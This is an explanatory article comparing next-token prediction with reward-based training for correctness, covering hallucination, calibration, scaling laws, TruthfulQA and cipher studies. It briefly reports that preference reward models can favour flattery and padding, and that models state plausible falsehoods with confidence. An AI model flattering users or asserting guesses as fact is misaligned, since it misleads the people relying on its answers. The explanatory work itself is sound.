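# Next-token prediction and training for correct answers in language models

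## The two objectives and what counts as a reliable answer

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants, calculates how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing, then train it on example answers, people's preferences and rewards for correct results. Users mostly want correct results, but a probable continuation can be false.

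Predicting text and being right are the objectives of different stages of training, and today's assistants go through both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining, then further training to turn the result into an assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes both training on diverse datasets and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs.

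Asking for a little-known person's birthday shows the difference. The question has one right answer, which nobody can work out from general principles, and a wrong date looks exactly like a right one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the openly available model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Researchers call such an output a hallucination, a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence.

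### From tokens to an answer

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for Claude, so a common word may be one token and an unusual surname several. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability distribution over the next token, which assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability should fall on "Paris". If the text is a little-known person's name followed by "was born on", the probability may be spread across many dates.

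A rule has to pick each token from the model's probability distribution. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) represents the distribution as a line of length 1, cut into pieces as long as the probabilities of the tokens they stand for. Sampling is like throwing a dart at the line and taking the token it hits. Greedy decoding takes the longest piece, which is the most likely token. A setting called temperature rescales the pieces before the throw. A low temperature lengthens the long pieces and shrinks the short ones, and a high temperature makes their lengths more equal. The program adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes a new distribution, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

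Sampling can therefore give a different birthday on every attempt, as it did with DeepSeek-V3. Greedy decoding would give the same date every time, but that isn't evidence that the date is right, because the choice depends only on the model's own probabilities.

Greedy decoding does not guarantee the most likely complete answer. Suppose a model gives "July" a probability of 0.6 and "June" 0.4. After "July", it divides the probability evenly among three days, while after "June", it gives the 15th a probability of 1. Greedy decoding picks "July" and ends with a date whose total probability is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, although "June 15" has a probability of 0.4.

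### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The training text includes web pages, textbooks, academic papers, computer code and machine-written text, with web pages usually making up a large portion, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate models at this stage. The model receives the beginning of a passage and is trained to give high probability to the token that follows. No one needs to label the text, because the passage itself contains the next token. Some developers add mid-training on a smaller, often specialised, set of texts.

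The product is a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages, describes its behaviour this way: "A base model does not answer you. It continues you." Given the birthday question, a base model might produce a date, but it might equally produce a second quiz question, since on many web pages one question follows another. Anthropic notes that pretrained models are not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions.

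Post-training is everything after pretraining, and only part of it rewards correctness. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect instructions with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses. The formulas in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) show that the objective hardly changes. The model still learns to give high probability to each next token, but the tokens now belong to a chosen response that follows an instruction. *Controllable AI* (2026) argues that this stage mostly shapes how a model responds and adds little new raw ability.

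Preference training usually comes next. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. The comparisons record which answer people liked, which is often but not always the correct one. In the common version, a second model learns to imitate these judgments and then scores answers, and *What Broke & Why* warns that flattery and padding can get undeservedly high scores.

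Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model directly on whether its answers are correct. The model attempts a task, and a program checks whether the number matches the answer key or the computer code passes its tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes its use for tasks that require factual correctness, such as mathematics and programming. The same method works for a question about someone's birthday if the true date is available to check against.

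### The two objectives side by side

Next-token prediction minimises this quantity:

L = E[−log p(x)]

Here x is a text from the training data, p(x) is the probability the model gives the whole text, and E is the average over all such texts. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so each token adds a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of its probability. If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the text has probability 0.09, and the penalties are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.11, or 2.41 in all. Dividing the total by the number of tokens gives the cross-entropy loss, which developers usually watch during pretraining.

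Training for correctness maximises a different quantity:

J = E[r(question, answer)]

The reward r is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average is now over questions and the answers the model produces, whereas L is an average over existing texts. *Controllable AI* gives the general form, in which the reward may also represent human preferences.

J depends on a definition of "right" that comes from outside the model. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) defines it by attaching a set of valid answers to each question. J is then the average probability that the model produces an answer in that set, which is its expected accuracy. Answers are judged against a ground truth, such as an entry in an answer key or, for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, a structure that scientists have measured.

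If a web page contains the sentence "She was born on 9 October", L falls when the model gives "9 October" a higher probability in that place. L falls in the same way if the page has the date wrong, because the formula contains only the text and the model's probabilities, with no term for truth. L also depends on wording, so a model that put most of its probability on "Her birthday is 9 October" would have a higher loss even if the date were right, because the page phrases it differently. On a page of 1,000 tokens, if the date were a single token, raising its probability from 0.01 to 1 would lower the page's average loss by less than 0.005.

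J depends on much less. A good grader gives 1 to "9 October", "October 9th" or a full sentence containing that date. It gives 0 to both 10 October and 3 March, although 10 October is only one day off. The formula does not include the confidence of the wording or the reasoning that led to the date. If "I don't know" counts as not right, it also earns 0.

The penalties also differ in size. As the probability of a token approaches zero, −log p grows without limit, so L heavily penalizes a model for assigning near-zero probability to a token that does appear in the text. Under J, a model can lose at most 1 on any question.

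Pretraining can still teach facts. When the likely continuation is also true, lowering L makes a correct answer more probable, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, observe that models rarely hallucinate the capitals of countries. But this link to truth depends on the text. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested sixteen openly available models on four sets of reasoning problems. As a model works through a problem, its probability usually becomes concentrated on fewer possible answers. In base models, this narrowing did not reliably accompany a higher probability for the right answer. The connection was generally stronger in models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning or training for reasoning, though it could weaken on problems too hard for the model.

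### Measuring reliability

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a company article on the 2025 paper of the same name, lists three possible outcomes for a question with a single right answer: an accurate response, an error or an abstention. A model abstains when it declines to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". A model might, for example, answer 60 of 100 factual questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstain on the other 20. The definitions below follow *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) but use plainer names.

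| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right answers ÷ all questions | 60% |
| Error rate | wrong answers ÷ all questions | 20% |
| Abstention rate | abstentions ÷ all questions | 20% |
| Coverage | attempted answers ÷ all questions | 80% |
| Error rate among attempted answers | wrong answers ÷ attempted answers | 25% |

A person who reads one of the model's definite answers, knowing nothing else about it, has a 25% chance of being misled. The 20% error rate understates that risk because its denominator includes the questions on which the model abstained. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* says the error rate for attempted answers must be read together with coverage, because a model that answered one easy question correctly and abstained on 99 would have no errors but would be almost useless.

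Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they give wrong answers. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got about 76% wrong and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 54%, so even the model that abstained far more often was wrong more often than right when it answered.

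Papers calculate "hallucination rates" in different ways. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* divides wrong answers by all questions, which would give 20% in the invented set. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test of 6,000 questions across 42 topics, divides wrong answers by all questions that the model did not get right. The invented model would then score 50%, since 20 of its 40 failures were false answers and the rest were abstentions. On that test GPT-5, at its high setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore gave a false answer to about 81% of the remaining 61% of questions, or roughly half of all the questions.

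Accuracy and error rate can rise together. On the public part of the same test, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. Whether such a change makes a model more reliable depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the person asking.

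Mistakes by the grader, meaning whatever decides if an answer is right, also affect all these counts. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a grader requiring an exact match can reject a valid answer because the answer key lacks that form of a name. Some of the errors counted against a model are therefore errors in the key.

A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it assigns a probability of 90% are right about 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Suppose the invented model assigns 90% confidence to 50 of its 80 attempted answers and 50% to the other 30. If it is well calibrated, about 45 answers in the first group and 15 in the second will be right, for the total of 60 in the table. A second model could have the same 60 right answers, 20 wrong answers and 20 abstentions but assign 99% confidence to all 80 attempted answers. Its results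 in the table would be identical, but it would be badly calibrated, since only 75% of those answers were right.

The model may state the probabilities in words, or its distribution over tokens may imply them. Pretraining does comparatively well on the second kind. Kalai and colleagues cite a formal result that minimising cross-entropy leads to calibration, and evidence that pretrained models are calibrated in related senses. But calibrated probabilities do not make the written answer reliable. A model with no information about a person's birthday could give each of 365 days a probability of 1/365, and over many such people those probabilities would be accurate. If it then samples one date and writes "She was born on 3 July", the date will be wrong about 364 times in 365, and a reader cannot tell from the sentence that the model gave that date a probability of only 1/365.

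## Why text supplies its own labels

Training a model on right and wrong answers requires someone to supply the right ones. Pretraining avoids this by taking its labels from the text itself, an approach researchers call self-supervised learning.

### Labels from one sentence

If each word and the full stop in "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw." is one token, a program can cut the sentence into six training examples, each with a context and the token that follows. The probabilities below are invented, and the last column shows how surprising each token was, in bits.

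| Context | Next token (the label) | Model's probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie | Curie | 1/4 | 2 |
| Marie Curie | was | 1/4 | 2 |
| Marie Curie was | born | 1/8 | 3 |
| Marie Curie was born | in | 1/2 | 1 |
| Marie Curie was born in | Warsaw | 1/2 | 1 |
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | . | 1/4 | 2 |

A text of N tokens gives N − 1 examples, or N if the developer puts a marker before the first token. Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the labels are the input sequence shifted by one position. Real training uses long stretches of text. For example, a program can take 1,001 consecutive tokens and use the first 1,000 as the input and the last 1,000 as the labels. The model makes all 1,000 predictions in a single pass, and its design prevents each prediction from drawing on later tokens.

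### Trillions of tokens, thousands of questions

In 2024, DeepSeek reported training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and in 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team reported using about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models. Sets of questions with checked answers are billions of times smaller. AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions and SimpleQA has 4,326. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, has 2,500, and its organisers offered $500,000 in prizes to the people who wrote questions for it. That is $200 for each question in the final set, not counting the expert reviewers' time.

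DeepSeek reports that pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.7 million hours of processor time, which it priced at $2 an hour. That is roughly 36 cents per million tokens for computing, excluding research and data preparation. At $200 each, labels for all 14.8 trillion tokens would cost about $3 quadrillion, more than the world economy produces in twenty years. This comparison favors text, because a question that took an expert an afternoon is worth much more than a single token such as a comma.

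All text supplies its own labels, but some text is more useful for training, and developers put a lot of work into choosing it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public text collections and public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared the results on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At the largest amount of compute they used, the newer text made training 12.0 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their models were tiny by commercial standards, so the ratio may differ for large ones.

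### Bits per label

The bits in the table come from a formula in Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*:

surprisal = −log₂ p(next token | context)

If a model gives a token a probability of 1/8, the token has a surprisal of 3 bits. The code with the shortest average length would also use 3 bits to send that token to a receiver who has the same model, so a model that predicts text better can compress it into fewer bits. Multiplying a cross-entropy loss computed with natural logarithms by 1.44 converts it to average bits per token. The model learns nothing from a token it predicted with certainty, because that token has a surprisal of zero.

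A right-or-wrong verdict on a whole answer carries much less. If the model has a probability q of being right, the average information in the verdict is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

A grader's right-or-wrong verdict provides at most 1 bit of information on average, when the model is right half the time. When the model is right nine times in ten, the verdict provides only 0.47 bits on average, because it is usually the expected one.

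The difference is greatest for a fact the model doesn't know. Suppose it gives each of 365 days the same probability of being a person's birthday. A page that states the date provides log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits of information. If the model instead guesses a date and receives only "right" or "wrong", it gets 0.027 bits on average, about 300 times less. A correct guess would identify the date, but the chance of one is only 1 in 365, and a wrong guess rules out a single day.

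The gap in information between training text and a right-or-wrong verdict grows with length. At 1.3 bits per token, a 500-token solution to a mathematics problem carries about 650 bits as training text, while a verdict on a 500-token solution the model wrote carries at most one bit. One verdict on each question in AA-Omniscience would carry at most 6,000 bits in total, about the same as 4,600 tokens of ordinary text, the length of a magazine article.

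But these counts weight every bit equally, and most of the bits in text are about wording. The Curie sentence carries 11 bits in the table, and only the one bit on "Warsaw" depends on knowing where Curie was born. The 3 bits on "born" distinguish this sentence from others that would have been just as true, such as "Marie Curie was a physicist". The 2 bits on the full stop record that the writer did not add "in 1867". A model needs such bits to learn to write, but they don't help it get the birthplace right. The verdict's single bit is entirely about correctness, at least as the grader defines it.

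### What the label records

The label "Warsaw" records that somebody wrote "Warsaw" next. It does not record that anyone checked.

Suppose that "Marie Curie was born in" is followed by "Warsaw" in 90% of its occurrences and by "Poland" in the other 10%. A model minimizes its average loss by giving these words probabilities of exactly 0.9 and 0.1. The average loss is still 0.47 bits, because you can't tell from the context which word a particular writer chose. This remaining loss is the entropy of the text, and no predictor can get a lower average loss. Both continuations are true in this example, but if the writers who chose "Poland" had mistakenly written "Paris" instead, the lowest possible loss would be the same, and the best predictor would give "Paris" a probability of 0.1.

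### The argument that prediction requires knowledge

In a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, offered an explanation of how a model can gain knowledge from labels that record only what people wrote. His example was a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and names the murderer. Sutskever argued that a model has to have understood the story to predict the next word well when that word is the murderer's name.

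Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. To reach a low loss, a model must give high probability to the tokens that actually come next.
2. Some of those tokens depend on facts or reasoning, as the murderer's name depends on the clues.
3. A model without the relevant knowledge cannot predict such tokens as well as a model that has it.
4. If knowledge would lower the loss, training will find a model that has it.

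It follows that a model with a low enough loss has the knowledge.

The first premise is the definition of the loss, and examples of the second are easy to find. Predicting text can even be harder than writing it. Someone who writes "3127 = 53 × 59" on a web page may have started with 53 and 59 and multiplied them, but a model reading from left to right sees 3127 first and has to find its factors to predict the rest.

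The dispute is over whether a model can predict as well with shortcuts as with knowledge. It might learn that the murderer in detective novels is rarely the first suspect, or its training data might include a review that gives away the ending. These shortcuts work on many novels but not on a new one with an unusual plot, so the argument is stronger when the text is more varied.

Training may still not find the knowledge, because the reward for finding it can be very small. If a detective novel has eight equally likely suspects, solving the crime reduces the total prediction loss by 3 bits. At 1.3 bits per token, the total for a novel of 100,000 tokens is about 130,000 bits. The incentive becomes large only if the same skill helps predict many other texts.

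Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is about predicting text, not telling the truth. In many detective novels, a foolish inspector accuses the wrong person. To predict the accusation well, even a model that could identify the culprit would need to give the wrong name a high probability.

### Scaling laws and the loss curves of 2026

Developers had a practical reason to invest in prediction before anyone had settled the argument over it. In 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, reported that a model's loss on text it had not trained on fell along a smooth power law as the size of the model, the amount of text or the computing increased. The exponent for the amount of text was about 0.095, so doubling the text lowered the loss by about 6%, as long as the model was large enough to make use of it. Halving the loss would have taken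 roughly 1,500 times as much text. Although the returns were poor, they were predictable enough for a company to estimate what a larger model would gain before paying for it.

Two years later, researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Their model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, outperformed a model with four times as many parameters trained on about a fifth as much text. This finding increased the demand for training text.

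A scaling law predicts a model's loss but not what the model will be able to do. The best public record of how the two relate is OpenAI's. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models as log-perplexity, which is the same quantity. Pachocki argues that most other techniques in AI are ways of "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data.

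*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Across these three models, the typical probability given to the actual next token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. According to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (2026), Pachocki also links GPT-4's level to when it became productive for a model to reason in writing before it answers.

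Such small movements in an average could hide large changes in ability, if only a few tokens in a text depend on hard reasoning.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, after a break in February 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once.

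This record only partly supports the argument about knowledge. The test text is a small, fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, so a low loss on it is no evidence that a model knows anybody's birthday. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), says OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which would affect the comparison between GPT-4 and its successors. He also quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI matched the losses to abilities afterwards.

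Models have also become more capable with little or no change in loss. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had little difference in loss, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a gain that Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes largely to reinforcement learning. For models that anyone can download, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that scores on a broad index of abilities rise at constant loss at 52% of the rate at which the best such models improve overall, with a wide uncertainty range of 35% to 75%.

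Conversely, OpenAI's losses fell sharply in 2026 without a matching break in two composite measures of ability. METR researchers hypothesize that differences in how well models use a long output may explain the mismatch, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

None of this refutes the argument that good prediction implies knowledge, because that argument does not extend to whether the model gives good answers. Raschka holds that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. If so, GPT-4o and o3 may have had much the same knowledge. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, takes a similarly limited position in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can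 forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A language model's training text is too vast and mixed for anyone to list the knowledge needed to predict it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines planetary orbits, where the underlying law is known. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the geometry of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits by a force that grows with the masses of the two bodies and weakens with the square of the distance between them. The study tested whether a model trained only to predict positions would also learn Newton's force law.

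Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and wrote each as a sequence of coordinates, 20 billion tokens in all. Every coordinate became one of 7,000 tokens, each standing for a narrow band of positions. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token. On solar systems not in its training data, its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all the variation in the data.

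To find out what the model had learned, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the forces on the planets of our solar system. They gave it 1% of the true forces and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, although a model that had learned Newton's law should need few examples, because the force follows directly from masses and positions.

The researchers then trained the model on the sizes of the forces in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its output. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which depends on one of the masses but not on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law every time when they ran it on a comparison model that received the true masses,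 velocities and positions.

The reason may be how Vafa and colleagues simulated the orbits. They left out the planets' pull on each other, which is tiny beside the sun's, so every planet moves around the sun in an ellipse. A model that has seen part of an ellipse can continue it by geometry, without computing any force. The argument above depends on there being no shortcut that predicts as well as the law, and here there is one.

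In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the original orbit model's failure to its design. Turning coordinates into tokens removes the information about which positions lie near each other, so the model has to learn this during training, and they found that it had only partly done so. They then built versions that took in coordinates as plain numbers, with some noise added during training so that small errors would not build up. When given a long stretch of the orbit, such a model fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. When restricted to the immediate past, it formed an internal representation of Newton's forces. Both versions were trained to predict the next position, so the difference came from how the researchers had built the model.

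Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello, where a model reads a list of moves and predicts the next one. About 90% or more of the models' top predictions were legal moves. When the researchers trained a model further to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the real one, so it had recovered as much of the position as it needed to predict the next move.

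The researchers also trained models on small tasks in which every board had a random label of 0 or 1, to test whether two games that led to the same board would get the same answer. The transformer scored 0.70 after learning to predict moves and 0.71 without any training on games. Learning to predict moves raised the scores of four other types of network, but it made all five, including the transformer, worse at giving different answers for different boards.

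The orbit model was trained only on coordinates, whereas a language model's training data also includes physics textbooks. After "the force is inversely proportional to the square of the", the next token is almost certainly "distance", and a model can learn to predict it from the many pages where that sentence appears. A model that can complete the sentence may still be unable to work out the force on a planet.

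## Where likely text and true answers part

The orbit model could predict positions without Newton's law because good predictions did not require it. Language models have the further problem that even perfect text prediction would produce wrong answers, because the people who write the text are sometimes wrong.

### The mistakes of a perfect predictor

Suppose that 60% of the writers who answer a certain question get it right, 30% give one wrong answer, A, and 10% give another, B. For simplicity, each answer is a single token. If a model gives the right answer a probability of p and the wrong ones a and b, its average loss on this token is

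L = −(0.6 ln p + 0.3 ln a + 0.1 ln b)

Suppose 60% of writers give the right answer, 30% give wrong answer A and 10% give wrong answer B, and a model assigns these answers probabilities p, a and b. Moving a small amount of probability, δ, from A to the right answer subtracts about 0.6δ/p from the loss, because the right answer becomes less surprising, and adds about 0.3δ/a, because A becomes more surprising. The move lowers the loss until the two amounts are equal, which happens when p is twice a. The same calculation for B makes p six times b. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, the loss is lowest at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which are the writers' own shares. A program that samples from this perfect predictor gives a wrong answer 40% of the time.

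Only the right answer earns a reward under J, so J equals p and is highest when p is 1. The table shows a model moving from one optimum to the other, with the loss in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Probability of right answer, A and B | Loss (L) | Expected accuracy (J) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90 | 60% |
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.85 | 98% |
| 1, 0, 0 | infinite | 100% |

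More text from the same writers would not help, since it would only give the model a more exact estimate of their shares.

Greedy decoding turns a model that is right 60% of the time on this question into one that is always right, but only because the right answer is the most common one. If 60% of writers give the same wrong answer and 30% give the right one, greedy decoding is never right, while sampling is still right 30% of the time. Lowering the temperature has the same effect, but weaker. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which raises the right answer from 60% to 78% in the first case and lowers it from 30% to 20% in the second.

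### One token in two hundred

A model's accuracy can almost double while its average loss barely changes. Suppose a 200-token solution to a mathematics problem is correct if and only if one token, a plus or minus sign, is correct. Raising the probability of the correct sign from 0.50 to 0.99 cuts the loss on that token from 0.693 to 0.010 nats. This lowers the average loss over the 200 tokens by only about 0.0034 nats, but raises the chance of a correct solution from 50% to 99%.

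The model could lower its loss by the same amount if it made every token in the solution 0.34% more probable. The probability of the correct sign would then rise from 0.500 to 0.502, and the solution would still be wrong about half the time. Someone watching only the average loss could not tell these two improvements apart.

Training still pushes the model toward the correct sign. Each training example raises the model's score for the actual next token in proportion to 1 minus the probability the model gave it, so a sign at 0.50 gets a push of 0.50, while a token at 0.99 gets only 0.01. A word that the writer picked from ten equally good synonyms gets a push of about 0.90, if the model gives each synonym the same probability. Over many texts, the pushes toward different synonyms largely cancel out, while those toward correct signs add up, so a model can learn the sign eventually. But the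 loss doesn't give the sign extra weight, even though the answer depends on it.

### Imitated falsehoods

If enough writers share a false belief, the most likely answer to a question about it is false. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called such answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that are likely under the distribution of the model's training text. They distinguished these falsehoods from mistakes like GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). A model that predicts text better should make fewer arithmetic mistakes but give more imitative falsehoods.

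To test this, the researchers wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. They chose 437 of these by trying candidate questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarding those it consistently got right. They wrote the other 380 without trying them on the model. Models answered in full sentences with greedy decoding, and the researchers judged the answers. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false. Because "No comment" met this standard, they separately recorded whether each answer was informative.

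The best result came from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. It answered truthfully 58% of the time, and 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. The corresponding figures for a person with internet access were 94% and 87%.

Larger models were generally less truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Small models did better partly because their answers were vague. When the researchers asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. But vagueness doesn't fully explain the result, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which compared the probabilities they gave to ready-made true and false answers.

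To check whether the questions were just confusingly worded, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each of a set of questions to turn it into ordinary trivia. The larger models did better on these. The GPT-Neo/J result also matters because the researchers had not filtered any questions against that family. There is good evidence that many of the false answers were imitations, though it cannot show this for each one.

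These results are now out of date. GPT-4 still got fewer than 60% of the multiple-choice questions right, according to *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of how AI systems mislead people. By January 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance, according to the test's creators in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025). *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) gives scores for several openly available models, including 73% for Qwen3-32B, 80% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 82% for Qwen3-235B. Researchers use several versions of the test, so scores from different papers are not strictly comparable.

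Some of the multiple-choice scores may also reflect clues in the answers. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer of similar form. Nearly all models did better on the new version than the old one, which suggests they had not been relying on such clues. But the new version has clues of its own. *judging by the cover* describes a simple statistical model that can separate the true answers from the false ones to some extent without seeing the questions, using six features such as word count and whether the answer opens with a negation.

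The test's creators report that the trend with size also seems to have reversed, with larger base models now doing better even before post-training. One possible reason is that the web contains many articles debunking familiar myths, and larger models are better at predicting when a question is likely to introduce one.

Misconceptions that fewer people have debunked may last longer in language models. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compared people and chatbots on 28 statements about autism and found that, on average, the chatbots endorsed myths significantly more often than people did. Google's Gemini had the highest error rate, at 48.7%. But the chatbots did better than people on myths that the scientific literature has widely debunked, such as the claim that screen use causes autism. About a fifth of the human participants had a close relationship with an autistic person, so they may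 have known more than the general public.

### Ciphers and the pull of probable text

Probability can also mislead a model on tasks that don't involve popular belief, such as decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Each message has only one correct decoding, even if the decoded sentence is unlikely in English.

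In *Embers of autoregression* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 on ciphers and ten other tasks. They varied how common the task was on the web, how probable the correct output was as English and how probable the input was. They took the most probable sentences from a news service. They made less probable ones by having a language model swap in unlikely but grammatical words, and made the least probable ones by shuffling the words in those sentences.

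GPT-4 was much more accurate when the correct output was probable text. It correctly decoded 51% of high-probability sentences in rot-13 and 13% of low-probability ones. When asked to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the result was a probable sentence and 53% of the time if it was improbable.

How common a task was also affected accuracy. Rot-13 appears in web text more than 100 times as often as rot-12, although the two are equally hard to apply. When tested on all 25 possible shifts, GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and fewer than 3% for each of the others. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts but still had a peak in accuracy at 13.

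The probability of the input had little or no effect on most tasks. When GPT-4 encoded sentences into rot-13, it was right 21% of the time for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones. The exception was a task that asked for public figures' birthdays, which a model cannot work out from a name the way it can apply a cipher to a sentence it has never seen. All five models did much better on that task when the input was more probable.

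McCoy and colleagues had predicted this pattern from Bayes' rule, which gives

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

For a cipher, the first factor on the right measures how well a proposed decoding fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely the decoding is as ordinary text. The first factor should be zero for every decoding except the correct one, so the second should have no influence. But a model estimates the first factor imperfectly, which allows the second to influence its answer.

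In one test, the correct decoding of a rot-13 sentence said that people's names "were chanted for security reasons". The rot-13 forms of "chanted" and "changed" are "punagrq" and "punatrq", which differ by one letter. Suppose the model, going by the code alone, favours "chanted" by 9 to 1, but "changed" is 100 times as likely in that sentence. Multiplying the two gives odds of 100 to 9 for "changed", or a probability of about 92%. GPT-4 wrote "changed". On a set of such sentences, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced the more probable version more often than the correct one. When a model can barely read the code, its answer depends almost entirely on P(output). For example, GPT-4 once decoded a rot-10 message about a doctor of humanities as "To be or not to be".

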